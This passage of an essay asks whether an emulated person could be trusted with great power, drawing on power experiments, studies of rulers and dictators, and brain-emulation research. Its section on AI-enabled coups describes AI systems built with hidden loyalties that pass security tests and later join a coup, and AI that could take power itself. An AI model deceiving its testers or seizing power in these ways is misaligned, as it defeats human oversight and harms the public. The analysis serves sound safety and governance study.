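She stops at *n* if *c* is larger than *l*, and takes as much as she can if it is smaller. In this model, the size of the largest prize doesn't affect whether she takes more than her share. So if more leaders become selfish when given a fourth option, *c* must have fallen, and the researchers assume that power lowers it.

But a leader's guilt might not depend on how much she takes. Suppose she feels two dollars' worth of guilt whenever she breaks the rule, whatever the amount. She will refuse one dollar and accept three. Her character is the same, but the experimenters have offered her more. In this case the fourth option shows how much money it takes for her to break the rule.

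The effect of adding followers is also hard to interpret. With one follower, the selfish choice took $1.20 from one person, while with three it took 40 cents from each. A leader who minds how much any one person loses might refuse the first and accept the second without having changed. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that more powerful leaders did less harm to each follower. They suggest a better experiment, in which a leader gains power over other people while her dealings with one follower stay the same. If she began to treat that follower worse, neither the larger prize nor the smaller individual losses could explain it.

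Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, provide more direct evidence that power changes people. They also varied the numbers of followers and options, with real payments, but they measured leaders' moral reasoning as well as what they did with the money. Leaders with more followers reasoned less from moral principle. This is hard to explain by opportunity alone, since having more followers doesn't by itself make a selfish argument more profitable.

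DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), however, argued in *Does power corrupt or enable?* that the effect of power depends on a person's moral identity, roughly how central being moral is to her idea of herself. They proposed that power goes with more self-interest in people with a weak moral identity and less in people with a strong one. In both a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, they found that people with a strong moral identity were less likely to act in their own interest. According to Bendahan and colleagues, earlier researchers had found something similar when they compared people who keep account of favours with people who attend to others' needs.

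If DeCelles and colleagues are right, the governments should look for a candidate with a strong moral identity and might even expect power to improve her. The honesty result suggests otherwise, and the two are hard to reconcile. Honesty, as measured by a personality test, is a different trait from moral identity. DeCelles and colleagues also studied the feeling of power, whereas Bendahan and colleagues gave leaders control over actual payments. Someone who feels powerful may behave quite differently from someone who can take other people's money.

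Power may also strengthen whatever happens to be on a person's mind. Lamprinakos, Stavraki and colleagues (2024) found that power can increase or decrease cheating, depending on which thoughts it reinforces. Lamprinakos therefore advises finding out what people think about behaving ethically before giving them power. For Mara, though, the relevant thoughts would be those she has during her years in power, and nobody can ask her about them in advance.

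*On power and its corrupting effects*, a review that mostly argues that power changes people, describes brain-imaging research that shows power both changing people and bringing out traits they already had. Power made people more bothered by receiving less than others and less bothered by receiving more. Brain activity that the researchers linked to restraint was weaker in powerful people, particularly those already inclined to put themselves first.

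### Which findings have held up

Many experiments on power give volunteers no actual power. The volunteers recall a time when they had power over someone, or work with words connected with power, and the experimenters assume that this makes them feel powerful. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports three studies that used these standard methods and were preregistered, meaning that their plans were registered in advance. In the first two, the exercises didn't make people feel more powerful or change how much they worried about their reputations. This leaves open whether real power makes people care less about their reputations, but it casts doubt on many older studies that relied on the same exercises.

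Lammers and colleagues, who defend the method, found that recalling power affects confidence, disobedience and unethical behaviour differently depending on how easily the memory comes. They offer this as one explanation for failed replications. It may be right, but it also makes the original findings harder to apply, because an effect that depends on how easily students remember having power doesn't tell us much about people who are actually in charge. *Social and Personal Power* re-examined the difference between power over others and power over one's own life. It found no effect on bold behaviour compared with a control group, and attributed this to a change in the instructions.

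In 2003 Dacher Keltner and colleagues proposed that power turns people's attention to rewards and makes them act more freely, while lack of power makes them watch for threats and hold back. Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025) tested this theory in *The approach-inhibition theory of power*, a meta-analysis of 813 independent samples with 269,534 participants, and found good support for it. Power affected people mainly through their emotions, and it increased boldness more than lack of power increased caution.

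In *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), an article from the W. P. Carey School of Business at Arizona State University, Sabey says the boldness that comes with power can lead people to help others and speak up, but also to aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment. He compares power to caffeine, which "enhances or ignites what would normally be there". On this view, power reveals what people are already like, so he advises companies to choose the right people or train them before they take charge. But he admits that researchers don't yet know how to get the benefits without the risks.

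Two other recent meta-analyses found more mixed effects. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 48 papers with 14,871 participants and found no significant overall effect of a temporary sense of power on how much people helped others, though the effect depended on whether other people could see the behaviour. Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, separated actual power from the feeling of power across 154 papers and found that the feeling predicted behaviour better. Actual power made people bolder and less restrained by making them feel powerful, but it also had a direct effect that made them more restrained.

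There is therefore weak support for the claim that power simply makes people worse and strong support for the claim that it makes them act more freely on their wishes, although a meta-analysis can't repair faults in the studies it combines. The evidence for Bendahan and colleagues' finding that leaders took more money when they had more followers and options is in between. It comes from two experiments with real payments, but both used students at a Swiss business school, and Giurge and colleagues' work supports the finding only in part.

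### What this means for vetting Mara

The largest prize in the second of those experiments was about three dollars a decision, and the leaders went home with $59 on average. Mara would have a chance to control the most powerful technology in the world. It isn't clear whether the higher stakes would make her more or less likely to abuse her position. Some people who would pocket three dollars without much thought would think hard before betraying several governments, and some who would never steal three dollars might be tempted by the programme, especially if they had good plans for it.

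The volunteers' power also lasted for a session at most. If power corrupts people over years, as flattery accumulates and old friends stop disagreeing, experiments this short could not detect it. Even when the payments were anonymous, the volunteers knew that researchers were recording their choices, and wanting to seem honest probably made them behave somewhat better. On the other hand, the leaders faced no risk of exposure or punishment. Bendahan and colleagues note that most real leaders consider the chance of getting caught, and suggest adding that risk to future experiments.

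Researchers assign power at random to separate its effects from the traits of the people who seek it. But nobody would choose Mara at random, and an ambitious candidate may differ from a student assigned to lead for fifteen minutes.

What vetting could achieve depends on whether power changes people or reveals what they are already like. If it reveals a fixed trait, the biological Mara already has that trait, and her investigators could in principle find it before the scan, though only with a test that tempts her in the right way. If power changes people, the investigators could examine her for two years and find nothing, because the change would not have happened yet. They would then have to rely on watching her afterwards.

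Power seems mostly to amplify what people already want, but it also seems to change them. Leaders in Giurge and colleagues' study reasoned differently when they had more followers, and honest leaders in the Swiss experiments became more selfish along with everyone else. Vetting would still be worthwhile, because an honest candidate would start out behaving better and a strong moral identity may help, but it would be much less reliable than if character were fixed.

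Copying could help a little. Researchers can never see what the same person would have done without power, so they compare groups. The governments could start two copies of Mara from the same snapshot, put one in charge of a staged laboratory and make the other an ordinary researcher, then give both the same small chance to cheat a colleague. If the one in charge cheated and the other didn't, in pair after pair, the governments would have learned in advance that Mara reliably changes when given power, even if most people don't. It would still be hard to stage power convincingly.

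## The record of people who held great power

Kings, dictators and mayors hold real power, sometimes for decades, which no laboratory experiment can reproduce. But they do not gain power at random. A country in trouble may turn to a certain kind of leader, and if it then does badly, it is hard to know whether the leader or the existing trouble was the cause.

### How much one ruler matters

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, found a way around this problem. Some leaders die in office from heart attacks or plane crashes, at times unrelated to the state of the economy. If leaders make no difference, growth should change no more around these deaths than in other years. Jones and Olken collected 57 such deaths between 1945 and 2000, leaving out assassinations because they might be a response to events. They then compared average growth in the five years before each death with the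 five years after.

The variance of changes in growth was 31 percent higher around leaders' deaths than in ordinary years. A leader who is better by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average leader and one who beats five in six, adds an estimated 1.5 percentage points or so to growth each year. For autocrats the estimate was 2.1 points, enough to make a country about 23 percent richer after a decade. No effect was detectable for leaders of democracies. Even among autocrats, the effect was strong in regimes without political parties and absent in regimes that had them.

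Growth depends on a ruler's competence as much as on her decency, so these figures don't measure goodness. Jones and Olken also found that neither a leader's age nor the length of her rule predicted how growth changed when she died. If power made rulers steadily worse, growth should have improved most after the deaths of long-serving ones. The result counts a little against Dearnaley's guess that a good person with unlimited power would go bad after about ten years, though an autocrat could become much crueller without slowing the economy.

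Modern autocrats mostly fought for their positions, whereas hereditary monarchs got theirs by birth. In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025) studied 339 European monarchs in 13 states between about 1000 and 1800. To isolate the effect of a monarch's ability, they used inbreeding, which affected ability but should otherwise have been unrelated to how well the state was doing. Royal families married their relatives for centuries without knowing that this harmed their children. They estimated that a monarch whose ability was one standard deviation higher enlarged the state's territory by 16 percent and its urban population by 14 percent. Ability made almost no difference where parliaments or other bodies seriously limited the monarch's power.

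Territory is an odd measure of success, since neighbours lost what an able king gained. A more capable ruler was better for his own state but sometimes worse for the one next door, and the several billion people outside Mara's programme could be in the neighbours' position.

Both studies found that the choice of person matters a great deal when nothing else restrains her, but very little otherwise. Countries that restrain their leaders also differ in other ways, and Jones and Olken say they can't separate the effect of limits on a leader's power from the effect of how a country selects and removes leaders. Still, the governments should expect the vetting of Mara to matter most if their other controls fail, because it would then be their only protection.

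### Mayors in their last term

Brazilian mayors may serve two consecutive terms, so only first-term mayors can seek re-election. In 2003 the federal government began choosing towns by public lottery and sending auditors, usually ten to fifteen for about a week, to check how each town had spent federal money. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used the reports on 476 towns to add up the money lost to rigged contracts, inflated prices and theft. In one town, officials posted each call for bids to supply school lunches an hour before the deadline, and only a firm owned by the mayor's brother ever met it.

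Towns lost 5.5 percent of the audited money under first-term mayors and 7.4 percent under second-term mayors. After allowing for other differences between the towns and mayors, Ferraz and Finan concluded that mayors who could still win re-election took 27 percent less than those who could not.

Ferraz and Finan compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who went on to win their next election, because mayors who have won twice might be more skilful at both campaigning and stealing. The gap in corruption remained. It also remained when they compared mayors with equal political experience, to check whether people learn to steal on the job, although they couldn't rule out learning altogether. The two groups of mayors differed little in towns with local media or a public prosecutor. In towns without local media, the prospect of re-election reduced corruption by 9 percentage points.

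In the deterrence condition, a second term is part of *v*, because a mayor who steals may lose it. A reporter or a prosecutor raises *q*, the chance of getting caught, and so restrains even a mayor with no election to face. Under the governments' plan to reset Mara every month, every copy would be like a mayor in her last term. A promise of better conditions next year wouldn't motivate a copy due to be deleted on Friday, unless she cared about her replacement, as a member of one of Shulman's superorganisms would. So the resets would limit how far Mara's character drifted, but they would also remove an incentive that seems to work on ordinary officials.

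The evidence on mayors is also mildly encouraging. Even under mayors who had nothing to gain from voters, less than a tenth of the money went missing, as far as the auditors could tell, though courts could still send these mayors to prison.

### How dictators lose power

Svolik (2012) argues in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* that dictatorships have no independent authority, such as a court, that can make leaders keep their agreements with each other, and that violence is always available to settle a dispute. He looked at every authoritarian leader who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and could establish how 303 of them fell. Insiders, meaning people from the dictator's own circle, the government, or the army and police, removed 205 of them (68 percent), as when Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped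 down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

When somebody forces a dictator out, it is usually somebody who worked with him. The count leaves out dictators who died naturally or handed over power under the rules, so fewer than two in three dictators overall fall to their colleagues.

Svolik also explains why this check sometimes fails. A dictator's allies can punish him for grabbing more power only by trying to overthrow him, and the attempt may fail, so they may let a small grab pass. Each grab they allow makes the next rebellion harder, and after several the dictator may be too strong for anyone around him to threaten. Svolik calls such rulers established autocrats, and their allies rarely remove them. Joseph Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign invasion brought down Saddam Hussein, and an uprising overthrew Muammar Qaddafi.

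Emulated Mara could become too strong in the same way without planning to. She might ask for sole access to one test system, then for an exemption from a review that had delayed her by the equivalent of several years. Each request would be reasonable, and no board would shut down the programme over any one of them.

### Power given up and power kept

Mao Zedong led the Chinese Communist Party until he died in 1976. According to historians whom Svolik cites, he listened to others within the system before 1958 and later overrode them. Economic growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent afterwards, according to Jones and Olken. By contrast, Hu Jintao, who became party leader in 2002, handed over the leadership of both the party and the armed forces in 2012 after two five-year terms.

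Svolik explains the difference between Hu and Mao by their positions, although Hu may also have been the better man. Hu was first among equals, with two evenly matched coalitions around him, and people strong enough to stop him would have noticed if he had tried to stay. Mao had a following that none of his contemporaries could match. The party's rules on terms of office and regular meetings made a violation easy to see, but such rules hold only while somebody can punish the violator. Later events fit this explanation. China removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018 under Hu's successor, Xi Jinping, who began a third term in 2023.

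So Hu's departure is weak evidence about his character, since he might not have been able to stay. George Washington is a better example of restraint. In 1783 he commanded an army whose officers were furious with Congress over unpaid wages, and some of them talked of defying it. He dissuaded them, resigned his commission that December and went home. But even Washington would have had to fight to rule people who had just gone to war to get rid of a king. The governments need somebody who would hand back power when keeping it was easy. There are few historical tests of that, because the people who reach such a position have mostly spent years trying to get there.

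### Choosing somebody who never wanted it

There is reason to discount much of the record, because nearly everyone in Svolik's data wanted power and beat other people to it. If ruthlessness helps people win power, dictators are worse than a typical person would be in their place, and probably worse than the volunteers to whom experimenters assign power at random. Copying has a real advantage here, because the governments could choose to emulate someone who had never sought office, which no political system can easily do.

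Bashar al-Asad didn't seek power either. He qualified as an eye doctor in Damascus and was continuing his training in London when his older brother, whom their father had groomed to rule Syria, died in a car crash in 1994. Asad became president in 2000. His government had already raised public salaries and frozen electricity prices when protests broke out in 2011, and it first responded with concessions. Within weeks it was arresting activists and firing live rounds at demonstrators. He stayed in power until rebels drove him out in December 2024.

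One case is weak evidence, and Asad's father eliminated his son's rivals rather than vetting him. But Svolik's account of Asad's position suggests why a quiet medical career might not have protected anyone. Asad didn't control enough resources to govern alone, so he depended on a coalition that his father had assembled from old comrades, business leaders and party officials, who stood to lose a great deal if he gave way. Mara would depend on whoever controlled her computers and her budget, and they would press her to serve their interests whatever her character.

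### Helpers who can refuse

Dependence on other people also restrains rulers. In December 1989, riots broke out in the Romanian town of Timișoara after years of shortages. Nicolae Ceaușescu, the country's dictator, called a rally of about 100,000 people in Bucharest to condemn the rioters, and the crowd demanded that he resign. He offered higher salaries and then ordered the security forces to clear the square. The protests spread, and the army refused to keep using force. Soldiers arrested him within three days and executed him after a brief trial.

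Ceaușescu depended on the army more than it depended on him. Svolik describes this as a form of moral hazard, like the governments' problem with Mara, except that here the agents are armed. A dictator needs soldiers to put down a large revolt, and they can use whatever he gives them against him. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who ruled Tunisia, kept his army small and poorly equipped for that reason. Rulers also need officials to pass on their orders and workers to produce what they tax. Any of these people can work slowly, leak information, strike or quit.

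The possibility that people will refuse orders is a weak check on a ruler. Geddes, Wright and Frantz report in *How Dictatorships Work* that dictatorships still rule about 40 percent of countries and have committed nearly 85 percent of the mass killings carried out by governments since the fall of the Berlin Wall. In each of those killings, enough people obeyed the orders. But the possibility of refusal limits what a ruler dares to order, and most dictators don't know exactly where the limit is.

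### A staff made of software

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove even this check. They describe how one person or a very small group could seize power, even in an established democracy, once AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials. A head of state could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems he sells to others, such as military robots that pass every security test and later take part in a coup. Or a few officials could keep the best systems to themselves and use them for hacking, planning and weapons design to get ahead of everyone else. Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, discusses the work with Daniel Filan in the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

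To keep several parties involved, they propose that AI projects share their most capable systems with more than one institution and search those systems for hidden loyalties, and that governments buy the AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

They had in mind AI systems that engineers train to be obedient. Emulated soldiers would be people with consciences, which is better in one respect. If a ruler staffed his army with copies of one decent sergeant, the whole army might refuse the same order at once. But the ruler chooses whom to copy. Suppose one soldier in a thousand would obey any order. A human army of 100,000 would have about 100 such soldiers, too few for a general to rely on to clear a square. An emulated army could be 100,000 copies of one of them. The ruler could find him the way the governments vet Mara, by running candidates through a staged massacre and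 discarding those who hesitated.

Copying would also help Mara if she herself wanted to take over. An ordinary plotter must recruit people, any of whom might inform on her. If she needs ten colleagues and each has a 10 percent chance of reporting her, she has about a 35 percent chance of keeping the secret. If Mara could run ten copies of herself instead, she wouldn't need to recruit anyone.

A commenter on a forum post about the Forethought work argued that anyone who attempts a coup with AI has to trust the AI to carry it out, and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI systems have other aims, they could then very easily take power for themselves. Someone who filled the police with copies of Mara would run the same risk as a dictator with a large army. This might deter a careful usurper, but it wouldn't help the public much, since Mara would rule them instead.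 Mara herself would have much less to fear from her own copies if she attempted a coup.

### A ruler who doesn't age

Stalin and Mao escaped every threat that Svolik counted, and only death ended their rule. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, warns that emulation could remove this limit too, because digital people wouldn't die or physically age. Their values could stay in force for a very long time, which in the worst case could mean stable totalitarianism.

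Svolik's figures on how dictators fell make the warning easier to assess. The table lists each way they fell beside what might happen to an emulated ruler whose staff were all emulations of people he had tested for loyalty.

| How dictators fell, 1946–2008 | Number | An emulated ruler with a copied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders removed them | 205 | Few insiders would be disloyal, unless the tests had missed something |
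| Popular uprising | 32 | Copied soldiers would probably not refuse to fire |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | Strikes would matter less once software did most of the work |
| Assassination | 20 | The staff could restart the ruler from a saved copy |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | Still possible, unless the regime was stronger than its neighbours |

The last column is speculation, and it assumes that nobody else controls the hardware. Humans would still run the power stations and build the computers for some time, and they could refuse. An emulated ruler's values might also drift, so that the regime lasted but its aims changed. He could limit the drift by occasionally restoring an old snapshot of himself.

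A leader's death doesn't reliably improve a country's government. Good rulers die as well as bad ones, and in Jones and Olken's data, growth was almost exactly as likely to fall as to rise when a leader died, with an average change of about a tenth of a percentage point. But succession gives a country another chance, and China's growth after Mao shows how much that can help. If a board picked the wrong emulated person and she became impossible to remove, nobody would get another chance to choose.

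### Many emulated people

Defenders of emulation can reply that these fears assume only one emulated person, or one ruler with a copied staff. Engineers could instead upload many different people, starting with a dozen or more and perhaps eventually including everybody. Some would turn out to be cruel or power-hungry, but the others would band together and enforce rules against them. Most democracies get by in roughly this way, without vetting every citizen's character.

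Studies of leaders give this reply some support. Where parliaments limited Europe's kings, a king's ability hardly mattered, and democracies seem to do about equally well under most of their leaders. If emulated people could keep similar limits on each other, the governments would have much less need to find a perfect candidate.

Citizens can restrain each other partly because each has only one body. Suppose a hundred emulated people start with equal shares of computing power, and one of them finds a way to double his copies every day. A week later there are 128 of him and 99 other people. To prevent this, the group would need rules on copying and computer ownership, and an authority strong enough to enforce them within the week. According to Svolik, dictatorships lack such an authority.

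Emulated people would also be easier to oppress than citizens are. Citizens can gather in protest, as they did in Bucharest in 1989, but the owner of a private server could pause the emulated people on it, perhaps without anyone outside knowing. Democratic governments respect their citizens partly because citizens could make the country ungovernable, and a government might gradually lose interest in protecting people who couldn't. Defenders answer that regulators might find servers easier to inspect than private homes, and that the first people uploaded could write good rules while there were still few of them. That could work, but people have a poor record of protecting those who can't fight back, and countries with laws against cruelty to animals still have factory farms.

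An emulated person who runs at a hundred times human speed and starts six months before the others has fifty years to prepare for them. Governments in a race want to start with whoever is ready, which here means Mara alone. They could instead wait until they had a dozen people, chosen by different countries, and start them all on the same day at the same speed, with no copying unless most of them agreed. Mara would then have the kind of equals Hu had. The governments would lose time and have to put up with a lot of argument. The other eleven would also have to object to the first small thing she took, even if it hardly seemed worth the trouble.

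## Whether the copy would still be the person who was vetted

A dozen emulated people might keep each other in check, but each country would still want to know that the person on the server was the one it had chosen. Mara's investigators studied a living woman for two years, and their findings apply to the emulation only if copying preserves her character. Copying might preserve her memories and way of talking but change her character.

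### What researchers have built

To emulate a brain, researchers have to record what its neurons do, map how they connect, and write equations that fit both kinds of data. Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed progress in worms, larval zebrafish, fruit flies, mice and humans. The table describes one leading model for each.

| Animal | Neurons | What the model reproduces | What researchers compared it with |
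|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 300 | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical, using 136 neurons | Recordings from five neurons, activity across the network, and real worms' movement |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Swimming to hold position in a current, using a simplified network | Real fish's swimming and brain activity |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Responses of the circuits for feeding and grooming | Experiments on living flies, for 164 predictions |
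| Mouse | About 70 million | Responses of one patch of visual cortex, using about 230,000 neurons | Electrode recordings from mice watching moving stripes |

Researchers published the worm's complete wiring diagram, or connectome, in 1986, but nobody can emulate the worm yet. The model in the table includes fewer than half of its neurons and doesn't learn, whereas real worms learn to prefer smells they have met along with food. One reason is that the wiring alone doesn't determine what the neurons do. One team switched on single neurons in living worms and measured the effect on others, covering more than 23,000 pairs. Signals often travelled by routes the diagram wouldn't predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the connections.

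The fly model is the most impressive of the four. A group at Berkeley took the wiring of about 127,000 neurons from a fly's brain and gave every synapse the same basic strength, set so that simulated sugar on the taste neurons made a feeding neuron fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. The model then correctly predicted 91 percent of the results they tested from other experiments, such as silencing a particular neuron. But no neuron in the model fires until something stimulates it. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay on the review he led, points out that most of the virtual brain was silent, and that the virtual fly didn't fly, socialise, learn or sing.

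Schons considers a 2024 simulation the closest anyone has come to a true model of a human brain. Researchers at Fudan University simulated all 86 billion neurons, extrapolating the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's head. In a loose sense this was a copy of a particular person, but the scan was far too coarse to show single cells, and each simulated neuron had only a fifth to a tenth as many connections as a real one. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took 14,000 processors about ten hours.

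These comparisons would not show whether a model matched one individual animal. Even genetically identical flies differ in temperament, and one may prefer to turn left for days while another prefers right. A faithful copy of a fly should share its preference, but the Berkeley group's experiments on feeding and grooming didn't test that. One zebrafish project did focus on a single fish, recording about 70,000 of its neurons for two hours and training a program to predict their next activity. Training the program first on two other fish didn't improve its predictions, though Zanichelli and colleagues warn against concluding much from one attempt.

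The governments would have a serious problem if the first human emulations weren't copies of individuals. An Allen Institute article of May 2026 reports estimates of three to eight years for full emulations of a zebrafish or fly, and puts a human one a few decades away. Schons expects the first human emulations to be "generic, rather than personality-preserving", because teams will have to combine data from many individuals. If he is right, the governments won't be able to vet the first emulated person in advance, because nobody will have met her before she is switched on. She would be like Emma, whom Bradley and Saad imagined a company creating by averaging thousands of brain scans.

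### Fixed and changing connections

Suppose engineers overcome all this and map Mara's own brain. They still need to know how its neurons respond to each other from moment to moment, given their current connections, and how those connections change with experience.

Let *a* stand for the activity of all the neurons, *w* for the strengths of all their connections, and *m* for the brain's chemical state, including hormones and signals such as dopamine. Then, roughly,

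*a*(*t*+1) = *f*(*a*(*t*), *w*(*t*), input)

*w*(*t*+1) = *g*(*w*(*t*), *a*(*t*), *m*(*t*)).

Most brain models use *f* and keep *w* fixed. A Mara with fixed connections could probably hold a conversation for a few minutes, because her ongoing brain activity would keep track of what had been said. But she wouldn't form lasting memories, and by the next day she would have forgotten the meeting. She couldn't come to trust a colleague after months of working with him, or grow suspicious of a minister who had lied to her twice. A low mood building over a bad winter also depends on slow changes in chemistry and connections. So whatever Mara comes to know and care about during her century of work will depend on *g*.

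The governments might see an advantage in fixed connections, because a mind that can't learn can't drift away from the values they vetted. That would amount to resetting her every few minutes instead of every month. But she couldn't do any research that way, so they need *g*, and it has to be hers.

A small error in *g* is hard to see at first. Suppose, with invented figures, that a connection has strength 1, and that each day experience adds 0.01 to it while forgetting removes 1 percent, so it stays at 1. If the engineers make forgetting slightly too slow in the copy, so that it removes 0.9 percent a day, the connection will be 0.1 percent too strong after a day, 2.6 percent after a month, and nearly 11 percent after a year, which emulated Mara lives through in less than four days of real time.

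In this example the error levels off at about 11 percent. Real brains also weaken connections that grow too strong, so many errors may stay small. Others may reinforce themselves, since a slightly suspicious person notices more reasons to be suspicious.

Researchers know much more about *f*, which describes how a neuron responds within milliseconds, than about *g*, which describes changes over hours and days. The equations for *f* are decades old, and experiments support them. The slower changes depend on which proteins a cell makes, and nobody can watch particular synapses change across an intact brain. The microscopes that show enough detail need dead tissue, so researchers can examine each brain in that detail only once.

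*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the review's online summary (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), lists what a "minimal brain emulation" needs: nearly all the neurons, accurate wiring, different types of cell, and a model of each neuron that works at the speed of real firing. It doesn't list learning, though Schons does in his essay, where he says that no existing model has all the components he considers necessary. A team could therefore announce an emulation that met the published minimum but couldn't remember what had happened to it the day before.

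Mara may differ from other people mostly in her wiring, while everybody's connections change by nearly the same rules. Engineers would then only have to work out the rules once, from animals and donated tissue, and combine them with a map of her brain. The effects of some drugs suggest that this picture of the brain is only partly true.

### What drugs and injuries do to character

People with Parkinson's disease lose cells that produce dopamine, a chemical that helps the brain control movement and learn from reward. Doctors often prescribe drugs called dopamine agonists, which act in dopamine's place. Most patients move better, but some who never had trouble with money start to gamble compulsively, and others develop compulsive shopping, eating or sexual behaviour. Doctors warn families as well as patients, because patients may hide the problem or not see it as one. The behaviour usually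 eases when the doctor lowers the dose or stops the drug.

An old friend who had dinner with such a patient might notice nothing, since her memory, jokes and opinions could all be the same as before. The drug changes a chemical signal that reaches much of her brain at once, without rewiring it overnight. Brain models usually omit or simplify this kind of signal. The fly model, for example, treats the neurons that release dopamine as if they just excited their neighbours. An engineer who made the same simplification in a copy of Mara would be changing the system that these drugs act on.

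The patients already had a disease of the dopamine system, so their brains may be unusually sensitive. Still, people who take the same drugs for restless legs sometimes develop the same compulsions. Most patients don't develop them. If a dose leads one person to start gambling and leaves another unaffected, their brains respond differently to the same chemical change, and a single set of learning rules for everyone would miss that difference.

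Damage to the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead, can leave an even wider gap between how a person talks and how he behaves. In the 1970s surgeons removed a tumour and some surrounding tissue from that area in an accountant whom researchers call EVR. His intelligence scores stayed well above average, and in later tests he could explain what people ought to do in difficult social situations, so he would probably have done well in an interview for Mara's position. But he put his savings into a business his family had warned him against and went bankrupt. He lost one job after another and divorced twice.

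EVR lost a substantial piece of brain, so his case doesn't show what many tiny errors would do. Other patients lose a good deal of tissue elsewhere and remain recognisably themselves. The effect of an error on character therefore probably depends more on its location than on its size, and the usual measures of completeness don't account for location. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons (their online summary says 95 percent). A human model could meet the 90 percent standard while omitting 8.6 billion neurons, and the cerebral cortex has about 16 billion. A model missing half the cortex could therefore qualify, though nobody would deliberately build one that way.

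### Checking judgement as well as conversation

Every method that maps a brain's connections in enough detail works on a dead brain, which researchers have to slice or expand before they can image it. Unless somebody invents a gentler method, scanning Mara would kill her, so the governments couldn't give her and her copy the same hard decisions and compare their answers. They could compare the copy's answers only with the records she left behind.

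The investigators have good records of two years of Mara's decisions. But if the copying has worked, emulated Mara remembers those exercises and her decisions in them, so she could repeat her old answers even if the judgement that produced them had changed. The investigators would need new cases. The original could no longer answer these, so they could only compare the copy's decisions with the original's in earlier cases that seemed similar.

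The governments would also have to allow for the fact that people aren't consistent. Suppose Mara judged 1,000 cases twice, a month apart, and gave the same verdict in 850, while the copy, with no memory of the cases, agreed with her in 830. The copy would agree with Mara almost as often as she agreed with herself, but the 20 extra disagreements might all be about keeping a promise at her own expense. The governments care most about those cases, and an overall score of 83 percent would hide the disagreements.

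Researchers could record some of Mara's neurons before the scan and check whether the emulation's neurons behave similarly in the same task. Animal researchers already test their models this way. But Zanichelli and colleagues note that different settings of a model's neurons and synapses can produce much the same activity, so a match wouldn't prove that the mechanism is right. Researchers could also learn little from one afternoon's recording about how her connections would change over a year.

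Even animal experiments can't fully test whether an emulation changes over a year as the original would have. A mouse doesn't survive having its brain scanned, so researchers can't compare its later behavior with the emulation's. They could instead scan a hundred mice and check whether the emulations, as a group, learn a maze as fast as living mice and vary as much in how timid or curious they are. A good result would suggest that the learning rules were about right for mice, but it couldn't show that a particular emulated mouse had grown as timid as its original would have.

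The governments' best option may be to let emulated Mara live for a year or two of her own time, in surroundings as ordinary as they can make them, and compare her conduct with the record. They could look at how she spends money, whether she finishes what she starts, and how she treats people who can do nothing for her. That would probably catch a change as large as EVR's. Smaller changes would be hard to interpret, because the real Mara would also have changed if she woke up without a body. If the copy grew more guarded, it might be because of a copying error or because she had good reason to be.

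The governments care less about whether the emulation is exactly the woman they interviewed than about whether they can trust her. They could vet her as a new candidate, but then most of the two years they spent vetting the original would only have helped them decide whom to scan, and they would be relying on tests of a mind that knows it is software.

### Copies made from what people say

A digital twin is a much cheaper kind of copy. To make one, researchers give a language model a long interview with a person, or the person's answers to several hundred survey questions, and have it answer new questions as that person would. They score the twin by how often its answers match the person's own, which the model hasn't seen.

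Such scores can overstate how much a twin captures about a particular person. Suppose, with invented figures, that people who take a survey twice give the same answer 80 percent of the time, and that their twins match them 72 percent of the time. Researchers might divide 72 by 80 and report that the twins are 90 percent as accurate as the people themselves. But if a program that always picked the most popular answer would be right 64 percent of the time, it would score 80 percent by the same method without using any information about individuals, so only the twins' remaining 10 points would come from information about the particular person.

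Surveys also mostly collect what people say about themselves. In the Swiss experiments on power, most of the leaders who had said that a responsible leader wouldn't choose the selfish option later chose it themselves. Twins that relied on those leaders' statements would have predicted their choices wrongly.

More data about a person would help, but behaviour reveals only so much. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that a diary contains far less information than the brain that produced it. A language model trained on the diary would probably make up a plausible answer if asked about a childhood event the diary didn't mention, whereas an emulation would either remember the event or report that it didn't.

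The governments could easily make a twin of Mara from her emails and vetting transcripts. It would be a poor guide to her character, because she knew during the vetting that her interviewers were assessing her. If she had been an impostor giving model answers, her twin would give them too. If the governments put the twin in charge of the programme, they would be relying on a de novo AI that talks like Mara but got its aims from the way a company trained it.

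### Parts of a brain before a whole person

Engineers will probably be able to copy useful parts of a brain long before they can copy a person. According to one argument, this undermines the whole case for emulation.

Some components of an emulation are much easier to get than others. Fast electrical activity is easier to model than slow chemistry. The cortex, which repeats similar circuits, may be easier than the small and varied structures beneath it that are involved in fear, hunger and attachment. Researchers will get the easier components first, and some of them would be valuable to an AI company with no interest in emulating anyone. The most valuable might be the method by which the cortex learns. A company that had it could build a machine with a human ability to learn but none of the feelings that make most people tolerable to live with. That machine would be a de novo AI, so somebody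 would have to give it goals, which would bring back the value specification problem, possibly with less time left to solve it.

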